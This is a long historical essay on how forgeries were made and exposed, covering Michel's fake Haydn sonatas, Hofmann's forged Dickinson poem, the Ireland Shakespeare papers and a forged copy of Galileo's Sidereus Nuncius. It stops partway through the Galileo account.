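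Samuel Ireland complained that Malone had used handwriting to settle a question that should have been decided by taste. George Chalmers, another believer, defended those who had been taken in. The preface to Routledge's *A Supplemental Apology for the Believers in the Supposititious Shakspeare-Papers* (1971), a reprint of Chalmers's second book on the subject, mentions a rumour that Malone would answer the first one in full, but he never did.

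Malone's evidence was still partly stylistic, because spelling and vocabulary belong to a writer's style and Ireland was trying to imitate them. They worked as an independent check only because he had imitated what his readers thought old English looked like and had not studied how Elizabethans wrote. A forger as well read as Malone could have avoided *ande* and *amuse*, and later forgers could learn from Malone's book what to avoid. Ireland himself could learn quickly when someone gave him the facts. After Wallis found a genuine Heminges signature that looked nothing like the forged ones, Ireland soon produced others that resembled it and explained that there had been two actors of that name.

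Readers can also test features of style that spelling does not affect, such as metre. James Boaden, a journalist who had at first believed in the papers, attacked the metre of the *Lear* manuscript in January 1796. He argued that if the manuscript was Shakespeare's original, the actors who supposedly spoiled the play had turned clumsy lines into polished verse. One of the new lines for Kent, "By living men most shunned most dreaded", has nine syllables where the metre calls for ten. Shakespeare also wrote irregular lines, so one example proves nothing, but a reader can compare how often they occur in the manuscript and in the printed plays.

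Malone describes another such test from an earlier controversy. In the 1760s the teenager Thomas Chatterton wrote poems and attributed them to a fifteenth-century priest, Thomas Rowley. In an anonymous pamphlet of 1782, Malone modernized the spelling of some of the Rowley poems and gave old spelling to poems that Chatterton had published as his own. Either set could then pass for the other. The "Rowley" poems had seemed medieval largely because of their spelling, which anyone could add to a modern poem.

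## Winfried Michel's six "Haydn" sonatas

In 1993 several leading specialists accepted six keyboard sonatas as lost works by Joseph Haydn (1732–1809). Winfried Michel, a flautist, recorder player and composer from Münster, had written almost all of the music. He started from the genuine opening of each sonata, which Haydn had written down, whereas William Henry Ireland had only a few of Shakespeare's signatures to start from.

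### Seven lost sonatas

Around 1765 Haydn began a draft catalogue, the *Entwurfkatalog*, in which he copied out the first bars of his compositions. He did this partly because other people's music was circulating under his name. Schloen and Schrage (2026), in *Made by Haydn?*, estimate that about 1,300 works have been falsely attributed to him, including the one from which Brahms took the tune for his "Variations on a Theme by Joseph Haydn".

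The catalogue lists seven keyboard sonatas that nobody has found. For about two centuries, scholars had only four bars of each. In the 1930s the musicologist Jens Peter Larsen dated these entries to about 1767–70 from the catalogue's paper.

Those years interested scholars because Haydn's music seemed to change greatly. His earlier keyboard works are mostly light, but the Sonata in C minor is stormy and ambitious. Scholars usually dated it to 1771, though the last digit on Haydn's unfinished manuscript is hard to read. H. C. Robbins Landon, perhaps the most influential Haydn scholar of his generation, called the sonata Haydn's single but monumental piano sonata in the *Sturm und Drang* ("storm and stress") manner. Many twentieth-century historians assumed that a composer's style develops gradually, so they expected the lost sonatas to show how Haydn's had changed.

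Landon went further and described two lost sonatas from only four bars of each. In a volume of his Haydn biography published in 1978, he wrote that the sonatas, in D minor and E minor, must have been like the C minor sonata, "similar in mood, if perhaps not in perfection of language".

Reece compares the lost sonatas to the "missing link" in human evolution that Piltdown Man seemed to supply in 1912. Someone had combined a medieval human skull with an orangutan's jaw, and the result matched the theory of the time that our ancestors developed large brains before other human features. Scientists did not conclusively expose the forgery until 1953. Reece argues that forgeries succeed most spectacularly when they provide the one piece of evidence missing from a story experts already cherish.

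Van Meegeren had exploited a similar gap with his religious Vermeers, and Beltracchi had painted pictures to fit the titles of lost ones. Haydn's catalogue gave a forger more information than a title. It fixed the key, the speed of the notes and the opening idea of each sonata, and Landon's book described the mood.

### The photocopies from Münster

In early 1993 Michel sent a photocopy of a 65-page manuscript to Paul Badura-Skoda, a well-known pianist and musicologist in Vienna. He said that an elderly woman in Münster owned the original and had not understood its value. The manuscript contained six of the seven lost sonatas, and each began with the right four bars.

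The manuscript looked like the work of a copyist. This was not suspicious, since much of Haydn's music survives only in copies, and it meant Michel did not have to imitate Haydn's handwriting. A crossed-out stamp suggested that the manuscript had once belonged to a bishop's library, and a note placed it in a "Hegenkötter" collection in 1956. Badura-Skoda's wife Eva, also a musicologist, proposed that it came from Italy around 1805. She relied on a drawing of the watermark, which Michel had supposedly traced from the original.

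Michel left a gap in the manuscript of the B-flat major sonata, with a note that pages 35 and 36 were missing, and sent Badura-Skoda his own suggestion for the lost passage. In it, the main theme returns in the "wrong" key of E-flat, which Haydn allowed far less often than some of his contemporaries did. Badura-Skoda found this unconvincing. He judged Michel's work inferior to "Haydn's" and thought that his own completion suited the style better. Reece suspects that Michel may have written badly on purpose, so that nobody would think him capable of the rest, though he allows that Michel may not have known how rarely Haydn did this.

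### Why Landon and the Badura-Skodas believed

Paul Badura-Skoda told Michel he was quite sure Haydn was the composer because the sonatas were so original and had "so many unexpected and surprising turns". Eva Badura-Skoda had a scholarly reason to welcome the sonatas, because their wide range of dynamics fit her argument that the fortepiano, an early piano that can play loud and soft, was readily available in Vienna from the 1760s.

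She sent Landon the photocopy with recordings that her husband had made on a fortepiano of 1790. Landon heard the influence of C. P. E. Bach and, to his surprise, Domenico Scarlatti. He wrote in *BBC Music Magazine* that the sonatas showed a new interest in minor keys, silence and sudden changes of key, and clarified Haydn's search for a new musical language. This was close to what he had predicted in 1978. He took the agreement as a discovery about Haydn, but Michel could have read the prediction too. Landon had also said that the lost sonatas might be less perfect than the C minor, so a believer could excuse any weak passages.

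The music did contain surprises. In the D minor sonata, Haydn's four bars end on a chord that leaves the phrase open, and a listener expects an answering phrase that closes in about bar 8. Michel's answer breaks up into rests in bar 7, and then the opening starts again. In the B major sonata, which is stranger, the right hand keeps returning to a high F sharp for six bars while the chords underneath move from F sharp major to F sharp minor, D major and beyond. Soon afterwards the passage reaches its new key through a cadence theorists call a tritone substitution, a term more familiar from jazz. Reece says the wandering harmony would be striking even in late Schubert, who was born almost thirty years after Haydn supposedly wrote this.

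A listener could take such a passage as evidence of forgery or of genius. To show how easily an analyst can choose genius, Reece writes part of his article as if Haydn had composed the sonatas. He finds a precedent for one of the odd chords in Mozart's overture to *Idomeneo* (1781), and notes that the genuine C minor sonata also contains a chord that sounds ahead of its time. He argues that this is easy because music students learn to analyse works they already know to be great, so they look for reasons to admire an irregularity and seldom ask whether it is a mistake. Bredius had likewise found the *Emmaus* quite different from Vermeer's other paintings and yet wholly a Vermeer.

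Other recent discoveries had shown that lost music can reappear in unlikely places, which made the story easier to believe. In 1982 an audience member at a Haydn festival in Melbourne had handed the conductor Christopher Hogwood a plastic shopping bag containing what proved to be Haydn's own manuscripts of four string quartets. A lost mass by Berlioz had turned up in an organ loft in Antwerp in 1991, and unknown keyboard pieces by Purcell in Devon in September 1993. Scholars had been able to examine the manuscripts in all of these cases.

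One reason for suspicion, apart from style and handwriting, was that Haydn had not grouped these six sonatas as a set, although a manuscript of six looked natural because eighteenth-century publishers liked to issue works in sixes. Christoph Wolff, a music professor at Harvard, told the Deseret News that their entries were spread over two and a half pages of the catalogue, and that he had felt uncomfortable about all six appearing in a single manuscript.

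The match with the catalogue would have been excellent evidence if the manuscript had dated from 1805, because few people then could have known how those sonatas began. By 1993 any scholar could look up the openings in print, so the case for Haydn depended on the age of the manuscript.

### What the manuscript specialists saw

The Joseph Haydn Institute in Cologne, which edits Haydn's complete works, had also received photocopies from the Badura-Skodas. On 10 December 1993 it brought together twelve people, including Eva Badura-Skoda, to examine them. A large majority concluded that the sonatas were forgeries. Landon nevertheless announced the discovery at a press conference in London on the morning of 14 December. A German news agency reported the Institute's verdict a few hours later.

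The Institute's specialists noticed a forward slash and modern quotation marks in the subtitles, which would be anachronisms in a manuscript from about 1805. Small slips like these are good evidence because the forger was probably concentrating on the notes. Horst Walter, the Institute's director, said the manuscript was "overloaded with 'antique' elements" and imitated many different historical styles of handwriting. Ireland had made a similar mistake by putting extra letters in nearly every word.

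The strokes seemed to come from a steel-nibbed pen, which was rare until decades after 1805. This evidence was less certain than the punctuation, since a photocopy shows the shape of a line but not the ink or any scratches in the paper. A defender could also have argued that the manuscript was later, because the 1805 date rested on Michel's own tracing of the watermark.

Stephen Roe, a music manuscript specialist at Sotheby's, attended Landon's press conference and studied the opening page of the D minor sonata, which was in the press pack. He saw that the copyist had drawn the rests, the signs for silence, in a form that became common in handwriting only after music printing changed in the twentieth century. Musicians write thousands of rests and seldom think about their shape, so Roe had in effect found the kind of unconscious habit that Morelli looked for in painted ears, but one that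 could be dated.

Roe also noticed that a library shelf mark in the top left corner, "MS H 7A/F, Schrank 5, Lager 4", was in the same hand as the music and the Italian title. Librarians, not copyists, normally add shelf marks, and Roe thought it extraordinarily unlikely that one person had done both jobs. It was even odder that a copyist working in Italian had written the shelf mark in German. Michel presumably added it to make the manuscript's history more convincing, like the Flechtheim labels on Beltracchi's paintings, but it gave specialists another thing to check.

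None of them could examine the original. Michel wrote to Eva Badura-Skoda that "No-one and nothing could make me break my word" to the owner, and newspapers reported that the owner was too frail for visitors. An old woman may well want privacy, so the refusal alone did not prove fraud, but Michel could have offered to borrow a single leaf without naming her. Experts cannot test the original's ink or paper from a photocopy, and by then forgers had good reason to avoid such tests. Strykowski (2026), in *Changing Attitudes About Musical Counterfeits*, describes a "lost" Schubert symphony that surfaced in the 1970s and convinced at least one prominent scholar who studied the music, until a chemical analysis of the paper showed it was a fake. In an interview published by De Pue (2025) in *Book Talk*, Reece lists photocopies in place of testable originals among the warning signs of a musical forgery.

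The last piece of evidence pointed to Michel. A small press in Münster had published a facsimile of a harpsichord sonata by Giovanni Paolo Simonetti, supposedly an Italian Baroque composer. The handwriting of both its words and its notes resembled that of the "Haydn" manuscript. Simonetti had never existed. Michel had published many Baroque imitations under that name and under Tomesini, a near-anagram of it. He had not entirely hidden his authorship. The title pages say in small print that Winfried Michel "composed and edited" the music, though a reader could easily take this for the usual editor's credit.

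This evidence showed that Michel had very probably written out the manuscript. It did not show who had composed the music, because a modern copyist could have worked from a genuine old source. But Michel had presented the manuscript itself as the old source, and he never produced another. Without the manuscript, only four bars of each sonata connected the music to Haydn, and Michel had a long record of composing in old styles.

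By January 1994 most scholars had rejected the sonatas. Harvard cancelled Paul Badura-Skoda's recital, and the BBC cancelled its broadcast. Prosecutors brought no charges against Michel, who had not made much money from the affair.

### Could anyone have told from the music?

Some people resented this way of settling the matter. According to a *Guardian* article that Reece cites, Fiona Maddocks, the editor of *BBC Music Magazine*, spoke scornfully of "antiquarians" who looked at bits of paper and ignored the quality of the music. Samuel Ireland had made much the same complaint about Malone.

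The musicologist Michael Beckerman drew a different lesson in *The New York Times* in May 1994. He wrote that no musician or scholar would say for certain, from the score alone, whether the sonatas were by Haydn. He thought musicologists had no tools to prove the case either way unless a piece contained something impossible for Haydn, "like five measures of Joplin or Schoenberg". He asked what was so special about Haydn if someone else could write pieces that experts mistook for his.

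James Webster, a Haydn scholar at Cornell University, answered two weeks later that Beckerman was misinformed. He had a low opinion of the sonatas and quoted the Institute's statement that they had many technical faults and inconsistencies in their themes and large-scale form. Walter's account of the December meeting partly supports Webster. He says that the discussion dealt mainly with the source, but that the minutes record just as many objections to the music.

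Some specialists found fault with the music very early, but it is hard to know whether those faults would have persuaded anyone without the slash and the steel nib. The same people considered the handwriting and the music at the same meeting, and someone who has just seen modern quotation marks will probably be less forgiving of a clumsy modulation. Strykowski quotes Reece's observation that critics have repeatedly found unusual features brilliant in a supposed work by a master, then called them incompetent after learning who really wrote it. Around the new year, Webster told the Deseret News that the growing doubts were "a great pity", because genuine sonatas would have been of fundamental importance for understanding Haydn's development. He wasn't endorsing the music, but his comment doesn't suggest that its faults had made the answer obvious.

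People who had admired the sonatas did not change their minds about the quality. Paul Badura-Skoda still called them "precious musical works" in 1995, although he admitted that some passages were unusual. If he did not find the faults decisive even after he knew about the forgery, a list of them would hardly have convinced him beforehand.

Scholars already disagreed about Haydn's early keyboard music before Michel added to it. Reece compares five standard chronologies, which differ on when Haydn wrote many of the sonatas and whether he wrote some of them. Without the manuscript evidence, the six new sonatas would probably have been counted among the doubtful works, with Landon and Webster disagreeing about whether they were Haydn's.

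Beckerman was therefore right that the score could not supply proof, but he went too far in saying there were no tools. A scholar could count how often Haydn used a tritone substitution around 1770, or broke a particular rule of part-writing, and compare the new sonatas with the securely attributed ones. The comparison would not rule Haydn out, because he liked surprises, but six sonatas full of things he rarely did would be less likely to be his. The sentence Webster quoted from the Institute contains no examples that a reader could check this way.

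Listeners sometimes detect an imitation by ear. The Arts Desk's *YouTube hoaxer makes a very convincing Mozart* describes readers who quickly sensed something wrong in two online pastiches. The "Haydn" may have contained an error of musical grammar, and the "Mozart" struck them as wrong partly because its changes of key were too dull. The second objection would not have exposed Michel's sonatas, because their changes of key were far from dull.

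Forgeries may also become easier to detect with time. Holman (2023), in *The Strobach Syndrome*, traces musical fakes from the nineteenth-century Belgian scholar François-Joseph Fétis to Michel, and argues that people uncover them because they go out of date like other cultural products. Fétis attributed one concerto to the late sixteenth-century composer Emilio de' Cavalieri, but its harmony is closer to that of the eighteenth century. If Holman is right, listeners in 2050 may recognise Michel's sonatas as products of the 1990s as easily as Richardson recognised van Meegeren's Christs as modern. In 1993, however, Landon and the Badura-Skodas shared Michel's idea of what Haydn sounded like.

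### If the music is good, does its origin matter?

Landon took his embarrassment cheerfully. *Doubts cast on 'lost' sonatas* (Renton, 1993) reports him as saying that, if the sonatas were a fraud, "we have got to drag this guy to London" and make him produce more. Landon added that he wished he were such a faker himself. Eva Badura-Skoda called the manuscript a clever forgery but thought the sonatas still deserved to be performed, and in 1995 her husband released a recording of them credited to "Joseph Haydn (??)".

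Michel agreed that the name should not matter. He told the Badura-Skodas that staring at "authenticity" and "famous names" gets in the way of appreciating a work of art. This view has some merit. A change of key is just as effective when Michel wrote it as when Haydn did, and listeners go on enjoying misattributed pieces. Fétis probably composed the aria now known as "Pietà, Signore", which he presented in 1833 as a work by the seventeenth-century composer Alessandro Stradella. Critics were pointing out problems with it by the 1860s, but Holman counts more than a hundred recordings of it on YouTube.

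But Landon had valued the sonatas for more than their sound. He thought they showed how Haydn found a new style, and Eva Badura-Skoda thought they supported her history of the fortepiano. However beautiful the sonatas are, they are worthless as evidence about the 1760s. Writing them then would also have been a different achievement, because a composer who wrote the B major sonata's harmonies in 1768 would have been inventing them, whereas Michel had two more centuries of music to learn from. This difference is the best answer to Beckerman's question about what makes Haydn special. Reece points out in *Why You Really Can Forge a Musical Work* that music students routinely write exercises in the style of Bach or the Viennese classics. They can do so because those composers worked out the styles first.

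The false name also affected how carefully people listened. Spiegl (1994), in *Variations on a phoney theme*, joked that music lovers would have yawned at another batch of unknown Vivaldi or Telemann concertos. Michel had been publishing his "Simonetti" and "Tomesini" pieces since the 1970s, with his own name in the small print, but no one had called a press conference about them. Landon could already have found more of Michel's music there. Landon's praise after the exposure is better evidence of the music's quality than his praise before it, because he no longer expected a masterpiece by Haydn, although he still had his earlier judgment to defend.

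Michel has never accepted the word "forgery". In a 2015 letter to Reece, he called the sonatas "completions" and did not mention the elderly woman. He claimed he had enough compelling original material by Haydn to finish them in a few weeks, but would not say how much, because he wanted people to play the pieces as wholes. A completion would not have needed a bishop's stamp, a shelf mark or a note about missing pages. The 1995 edition lists Haydn as the composer and Michel as the person who "edited and completed" the sonatas, so a pianist who buys it could easily assume that most of the notes are Haydn's, though only the first four bars of each sonata have been shown to be his.

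## Mark Hofmann's Emily Dickinson poem

In June 1997 the Jones Library, the public library in Amherst, Massachusetts, paid $24,150 at Sotheby's for an unpublished poem attributed to Emily Dickinson. Mark Hofmann, a document dealer from Salt Lake City, had forged it more than a decade earlier and had been in prison for ten years for murder and fraud by the time of the sale. Nobody reported a mistake in his manuscript comparable to the modern punctuation and rests in Winfried Michel's "Haydn" manuscript. The library's curator exposed Hofmann's forgery by tracing where the poem's manuscript had been.

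Dickinson (1830–86) lived in Amherst almost all her life and published hardly any of her poems. Nearly 1,800 survive, mostly undated and untitled, some written on envelopes or wrapping paper. People could easily imagine another one lying in an attic, although scholars had not found a new poem for about forty years.

The poem at Sotheby's, "That God cannot be understood", has 39 words in fifteen short lines. The speaker says no one knows God's motives, asks why she should look for comfort in what she cannot know, and concludes: "Better to play / In winter's sun / Than to fear the / Snow". The poem is in pencil on blue-lined notepaper and signed "Emily". Someone had written "Aunt Emily" in red ink on an attached blank page.

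Simon Worrall, in *Emily Dickinson Goes to Las Vegas*, describes how the curator, Daniel Lombardo, raised the money. Sotheby's estimated the poem at $10,000 to $15,000, and the library had $5,000. On 31 May Lombardo appealed to the Emily Dickinson International Society at its annual meeting in Amherst, and by the night before the auction he had $24,000. He bid by telephone on 3 June and won at $21,000, which was his limit because Sotheby's added a 15 per cent commission.

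### What Lombardo and Franklin checked

Lombardo first compared the handwriting in the catalogue with manuscripts from the library's safe. These included a letter from 1871 and "A little Madness in the Spring", which Dickinson had sent to a friend in 1875, also in pencil and signed "Emily". He was not a handwriting expert, but the writing looked the same to him.

He then looked up the paper in *The Manuscript Books of Emily Dickinson* by Ralph Franklin, director of Yale's Beinecke Library and the leading authority on her manuscripts. The sheet had an embossed image of the Capitol and the word "Congress". According to Franklin's book, Dickinson had used Congress paper in 1871 and 1874, and the catalogue dated the poem to 1871. The poem was written in pencil, which also fit that date, since she used pencil more often from 1864.

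The subject also seemed to fit. As Worrall's book *The Poet and the Murderer* explains, Dickinson sent playful verses about religion to her nephew Ned, who lived next door and would have been ten in 1871. Lombardo thought the poem might be another. He finally telephoned Franklin, who had known of the poem since 1994 and was planning to include it in his new edition. Lombardo took this as an endorsement.

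Franklin had good reasons for his opinion. Dickinson's handwriting changed so much during her life that he kept charts of how she formed each letter in each period. In a 2002 C-SPAN television interview, *The Poet and the Murderer*, Worrall explains that she was changing from one form of small *e* to another around 1871. The poem contains both, as well as two forms of *d*. A forger who copied letters from whatever facsimile was at hand would probably have got this mixture wrong. Worrall says in the interview that Franklin compared the handwriting before the sale, but in his article he mentions only the telephone call.

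The Washington Times (2002) quotes Lombardo recalling that Franklin pounded on the table and insisted the poem had to be genuine, because "No one could know all these minute details about Dickinson's handwriting!" Franklin also warned him that people had forged Vermeer and Van Gogh, so they could forge Dickinson too.

But Franklin had published much of what he knew. According to IOBA's *Genuine Fakes*, Worrall told a 2002 symposium on Hofmann that the forger had used Franklin's research. If so, Lombardo may have checked the paper against the same book Hofmann had used to choose it. Malone caught William Henry Ireland because Ireland had copied a mistake from Malone's edition of Shakespeare, but Hofmann seems to have copied only accurate information.

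### From "Aunt Emily" to Salt Lake City

Lombardo wanted to exhibit the poem and tell visitors who had written "Aunt Emily". He compared the inscription with the handwriting of Dickinson's niece Martha and with copies of Ned's letters. Neither matched, but Dickinson had many cousins, so he was not yet alarmed.

On 20 June Lombardo asked Sotheby's about the provenance. Marsha Malinowski, a vice president, replied a week later that the seller wished to remain anonymous, and that she could say only that the poem came from a collector who had bought it from a Midwestern dealer who had since died. Three days later Franklin called Lombardo and suggested he speak to Brent Ashworth, a collector in Provo, Utah. Ashworth remembered Hofmann offering him an unpublished Dickinson manuscript for $10,000 in the 1980s, and after seeing the Sotheby's catalogue he believed the poem in it was the same one.

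Lombardo recognised the name of Hofmann, who had killed two people in Salt Lake City with home-made bombs on 15 October 1985, as his frauds were failing. The victims were Steven Christensen, who had bought one of his forgeries, and Kathy Sheets, the wife of Christensen's former business partner. In January 1987 Hofmann pleaded guilty to two counts of second-degree murder and two of theft by deception. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Mormon Papers Case Guilty Plea*, the plea deal allowed him to avoid a trial.

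Hofmann had also sold genuine documents, so Ashworth's memory did not prove that the poem was a fake. Deseret News' *Original Dickinson Poem Is Another Hofmann Forgery* (1997) reports that the library then found a passing mention, in a book about Hofmann, that he had admitted forging a Dickinson poem and had later seen it in print as a new discovery. A 1986 guide to collecting historical documents contained a photograph of such a poem. Lombardo studied the photograph under magnification and recognised the library's manuscript.

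This was much better evidence than another comparison of letter forms would have been, because Hofmann could match his *e* to Franklin's charts but could not change Ashworth's memory of the offer or remove the photograph from a published book.

His own admissions need more caution. George Throckmorton, who examined documents for the murder investigation, called Hofmann a pathological liar and thought nobody could tell which parts of his sixteen hours of recorded testimony were true. In prison, Hofmann also wrote a list of forgeries, on which Dickinson's name comes fourth among the non-Mormon entries. Worrall says investigators found it in 1989. However, Mayfield and Throckmorton (2006), in *Mythmaking and The Mark Hofmann Case*, connect the search of his cell with threats he had made against the parole board, and UEN's *Hofmann, Mark* dates the threats to around a hearing in January 1988.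 A forger might claim work that was not his, but this claim agrees with what Ashworth remembered.

The owner of another suspect document tested whether Hofmann knew its text. Anthony Marks, a Boston cardiologist, had bought the paper, supposedly by the frontiersman Daniel Boone, in 1984. He wrote to Hofmann in prison, quoted a little of the text and asked for more. Hofmann's reply included a misspelled word from the document. A dealer who had only handled the paper might also have known the misspelling, though he would have needed a good memory to recall it so many years later.

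Hofmann's Dickinson forgery had been mentioned in public before 1997. A 1988 public lecture, which Utah Tech University has in its library, named Dickinson among the people whose documents he had faked. But the buyers had no reason to think of Hofmann when they saw the poem in the catalogue.

### What Sotheby's knew

Soon after the sale, Michael Kenney reported in *New Emily Dickinson Poem Discovered* that Sotheby's had not revealed how it received the manuscript or where it came from. This was the firm's normal practice. Beltracchi had needed to invent a collection to explain where his pictures came from, but an anonymous seller could sell at auction without giving buyers any explanation.

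Worrall traced the poem from Hofmann to Todd Axelrod's Gallery of History in Las Vegas, which had offered it for $40,000. There is then a gap of some years before the poem reached Sotheby's. Worrall happened to be in Axelrod's offices when couriers brought it back from there. It is unclear how this fits with Malinowski's account of a collector and a dead Midwestern dealer.

Worrall concedes that his book does not quite prove that Sotheby's knew it was selling a forgery. He argues more convincingly that the firm should at least have checked the provenance. The 1986 photograph and the gallery's showroom were public, and either could have led an investigator to ask where Axelrod got the poem. Selby Kiffer, a senior vice president at Sotheby's, called it "an extraordinarily good forgery" and praised the paper, the pencil, the handwriting and the literary tone, all of which Hofmann had set out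 to match. Sotheby's refunded the library's money after Lombardo presented his evidence and Franklin pressed the firm to settle.

### Cracked ink and plain pencil

Hofmann's earlier forgeries had given laboratories more to test. Most concerned the history of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (the Mormon Church), whose teachings he had privately stopped believing. The Church's *Hofmann Forgeries* says he knew of documents that historical accounts mentioned but nobody had located, much as Beltracchi knew the titles of lost paintings. His most famous fake, the Salamander Letter, was supposedly written in 1830 by Martin Harris, an early follower of the Church's founder, Joseph Smith. It portrays Smith as a treasure hunter who met a white salamander instead of an angel.

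Comparing handwriting was an unreliable way to detect these forgeries, because Hofmann had also forged many of the samples used for comparison. Of 17 supposed Harris signatures sent to the FBI for examination, Hofmann had forged 14. Buyers who compared a new "Vermeer" with the *Emmaus*, itself a forgery, had the same problem.

Hofmann had also prepared for chemical tests. According to *The Forgery Murders* (Plummer, 1995), he cut blank pages from old books and made ink from an old recipe. He burned old paper to make the soot for the ink, so that carbon dating would give an early date. Because fresh ink looks too black, he treated it with household chemicals to age it.

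Throckmorton and William Flynn, a document examiner from Arizona, found the flaw after the bombings. Under magnification, the ink on some documents in the Church's archives had a cracked surface like alligator skin. The examiners sorted the documents by whether the ink was cracked before asking where each had come from, so they could not have seen cracks merely because they already suspected a particular document. They traced every cracked document back to Hofmann.

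They then tried to reproduce the cracking. Throckmorton found most of the ingredients for the old ink in a toy-shop chemistry set. After many experiments, the two men got the same cracks only when the ink contained gum arabic, a natural glue, and they bathed the finished writing in ammonia and hydrogen peroxide. Both chemicals had been on Hofmann's worktable. The bath made the ink suddenly more alkaline, which may have changed the structure of the gum. They also ruled out the environment and conservation treatments as causes of the cracking.

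Throckmorton later warned against treating cracked ink as a simple test for forgery. Hofmann's ink does not always crack, the cracks appear only at a certain magnification, and cracked ink alone does not prove forgery. Throckmorton had spent 120 hours on the single page of the Salamander Letter.

Another scientist, Roderick McNeil, measured how far iron from the ink had spread sideways through the paper. The iron keeps moving for about 22 years, but in Hofmann's documents it had barely moved. Mathiesen (1992), in *Forgery detection*, reports that a forensic specialist has since found a way to make a new document pass this test. He still trusts a result showing recent ink, but no longer trusts one showing old ink.

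None of this would have helped with the Dickinson poem. It was written in pencil, which has no ink to brown or crack, and McNeil's method needs metallic ink. Radiocarbon dating cannot show when someone wrote in pencil either, because graphite is a mineral. The paper was of the right kind and period, but a forger can write on a sheet that has been blank for a century. Dickinson normally used pencil for everything except final drafts, so it raised no suspicion. The red inscription was in ink, but even proof that it was modern would have shown only that someone had labelled the manuscript recently.

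### How much should the verse have counted?

Several people disliked the poem before the sale. Lombardo thought it read a little like a greeting card. The Dickinson scholar Suzanne Juhasz felt that if Dickinson had written it, "it was a bad day". Another scholar, Margaret Freeman, wondered whether Dickinson had copied it from her niece or an anthology. Neither woman said so at the meeting, where people were excitedly pledging money.

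Each weakness had an excuse. By 1871 Dickinson's greatest period was over, and she did write small "wisdom pieces" of this kind. The pencil suggested a quick draft, and the inscription "Aunt Emily" suggested a poem for a child. These excuses were reasonable, but they depended on features a forger could choose. Crime Library's *The Genius Bomber* says Hofmann later called the inscription a nice touch, though it gives no source for the remark.

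Lombardo saw a parallel in "The Bible is an antique Volume", which Dickinson sent to Ned in 1882. Both poems treat religion lightly, but Dickinson's calls Satan "the Brigadier" and Judas "the Great Defaulter", and Hofmann's contains nothing as surprising. The comparison is a little unfair, since Ned was about 21 by then and could appreciate a cleverer joke. *Capital Murder* (2021), a blog post on the forgery, complains that Hofmann's poem lacks metonyms, figures of speech that name a thing by something associated with it. This objection is more specific than calling the poem bad, but a poet does not have to use a metonym in every scrap of verse.

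Hofmann defended the poem as "at least better than her worst", much as Ireland's admirers had defended *Vortigern*. Hofmann may well have been right, but plenty of people could write 39 words that are better than a great poet's worst, so the poem's resemblance to minor Dickinson was very weak evidence that she wrote it. Its plainness was somewhat better evidence that she didn't, though far from decisive. The poem was also too short for a useful count of her favourite words or rhythms, and its length gave Hofmann few chances to make the sort of mistake that Malone found in Ireland's papers.

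If Juhasz and Freeman had spoken up, the society would have had a reason to ask Sotheby's for the provenance before the auction instead of seventeen days after it, though still no good reason to declare the poem a forgery.

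## When laboratory tests were not enough: a forged Galileo and the Getty kouros

Laboratories could test almost nothing in a pencilled poem on old paper. They had far more to test in a printed book and a marble statue, and the early results suggested that both were authentic. The book, a copy of Galileo's *Sidereus Nuncius*, was a forgery. Nobody has settled whether the statue, which belongs to the J. Paul Getty Museum in California, is also a forgery.

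### A Galileo with drawings of the moon

Galileo Galilei published *Sidereus Nuncius* ("The Starry Messenger") in Venice in March 1610 to report what he had seen through his telescope, including mountains on the moon and four moons of Jupiter. The print run was 550 copies, according to PBS's *Galileo's Moon*. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Faking Galileo* explains that the text had empty spaces for five etchings of the moon, based on Galileo's watercolours. A second press added the etchings, but some copies never got them.

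In 2005 the New York booksellers Martayan Lan bought a copy that had ink-and-wash drawings of the moon in these spaces. Its title page had the inscription "Io Galileo Galilei f." ("I, Galileo Galilei, made this") and the library stamp of Prince Federico Cesi, who founded the academy that Galileo joined in 1611. According to Doppiozero, the Italian dealer Marino Massimo De Caro sold it to them for half a million dollars, about the top price for an ordinary first edition. After experts authenticated the book, it was valued at $10 million, according to the notice for a 2013 lecture, *Forging the Moon, or, How to Spot a Fake Galileo*.

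The Berlin art historian Horst Bredekamp attributed the drawings to Galileo in a 2007 book. He found that they closely resembled Galileo's known drawings and had more detail than the etchings, and concluded that Galileo had made them as models for the etcher. In one drawing, though, the line between the light and dark parts of the moon ran in a different direction from the one in the etching. The historian of astronomy Owen Gingerich suggested that the draughtsman had misunderstood a sheet of Galileo's watercolours in Florence. Bredekamp thought instead that Galileo had misremembered what he saw.

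Bredekamp then brought together specialists in printing, paper and chemical analysis. Paul Needham, an expert on early books at Princeton, concluded that the New York copy was a set of proofs, the trial sheets printed before the main run. Printers in 1610 often stopped the press to correct a mistake, so surviving copies can show the order of the corrections. One page of the dedication exists in three successive versions. The New York copy had the earliest, which Needham found in only four other copies. Galileo had gone to Venice to oversee the printing and was the obvious person to have kept the proofs, so Needham's conclusion seemed to support Bredekamp's independently.

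The check was not independent, because a forger who copied a genuine book with early mistakes would copy the mistakes too. One of the four other copies, in Graz, had been available digitally since 1999, and Bredekamp now believes the forger used it as a model.

The laboratory results also seemed to support the book's authenticity. X-ray fluorescence found no modern elements in the ink or paper, the watermarks closely resembled those in genuine copies, and the vellum cover was from the seventeenth century. The team published its findings in 2011 in the two-volume *Galileo's O*. The team had taken no money from the book's owner, so a financial interest does not explain the mistake.

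### Nick Wilding's evidence

Nick Wilding, a historian of science at Georgia State University, reviewed the two volumes in early 2012 and doubted both the drawings and the signature. He also pointed out that the Cesi stamp differed from well-attested examples and that neither surviving inventory of Cesi's library listed the book. Needham replied that his argument about the printing didn't depend on the stamp. His reply was fair, since someone could have added a false stamp to a genuine book.

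By May 2012 Italian authorities were investigating De Caro for stealing books from the Girolamini library in Naples, which he directed. Wilding told Needham that De Caro had also handled another suspicious *Sidereus Nuncius*, which had failed to sell at auction in New York in November 2005. De Caro's record was a good reason to compare the two copies, though it did not prove that the New York book was forged, since a book thief would also have genuine books to sell.

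*A Galileo Forgery*, edited by Bredekamp and two others (2014), is the team's account of what happened next. Wilding sent Needham a picture of the other copy's title page. Both copies had the misprint "pepiodis" for "periodis", which apparently occurred nowhere else, and in both the letter P in the last line had an oddly wide foot. Needham traced the foot to a photographic facsimile printed in 1964. The genuine copy used for the facsimile has a pale flaw in the paper beside that P. The flaw became a black line in reproduction, and the retoucher left it in, apparently taking it for part of the letter. A sheet printed in 1610 could hardly have the same line in ink. Malone had also caught William Henry Ireland through a copied mistake.

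On the morning of 14 May, Needham wrote that the book was "absolutely not a forged copy", but by early afternoon he was worried. He examined it on 18 May and found no sign that it had been printed from photographic plates. On 31 May he put it beside a genuine copy at Columbia University, and within about twenty minutes he was certain it was a forgery.

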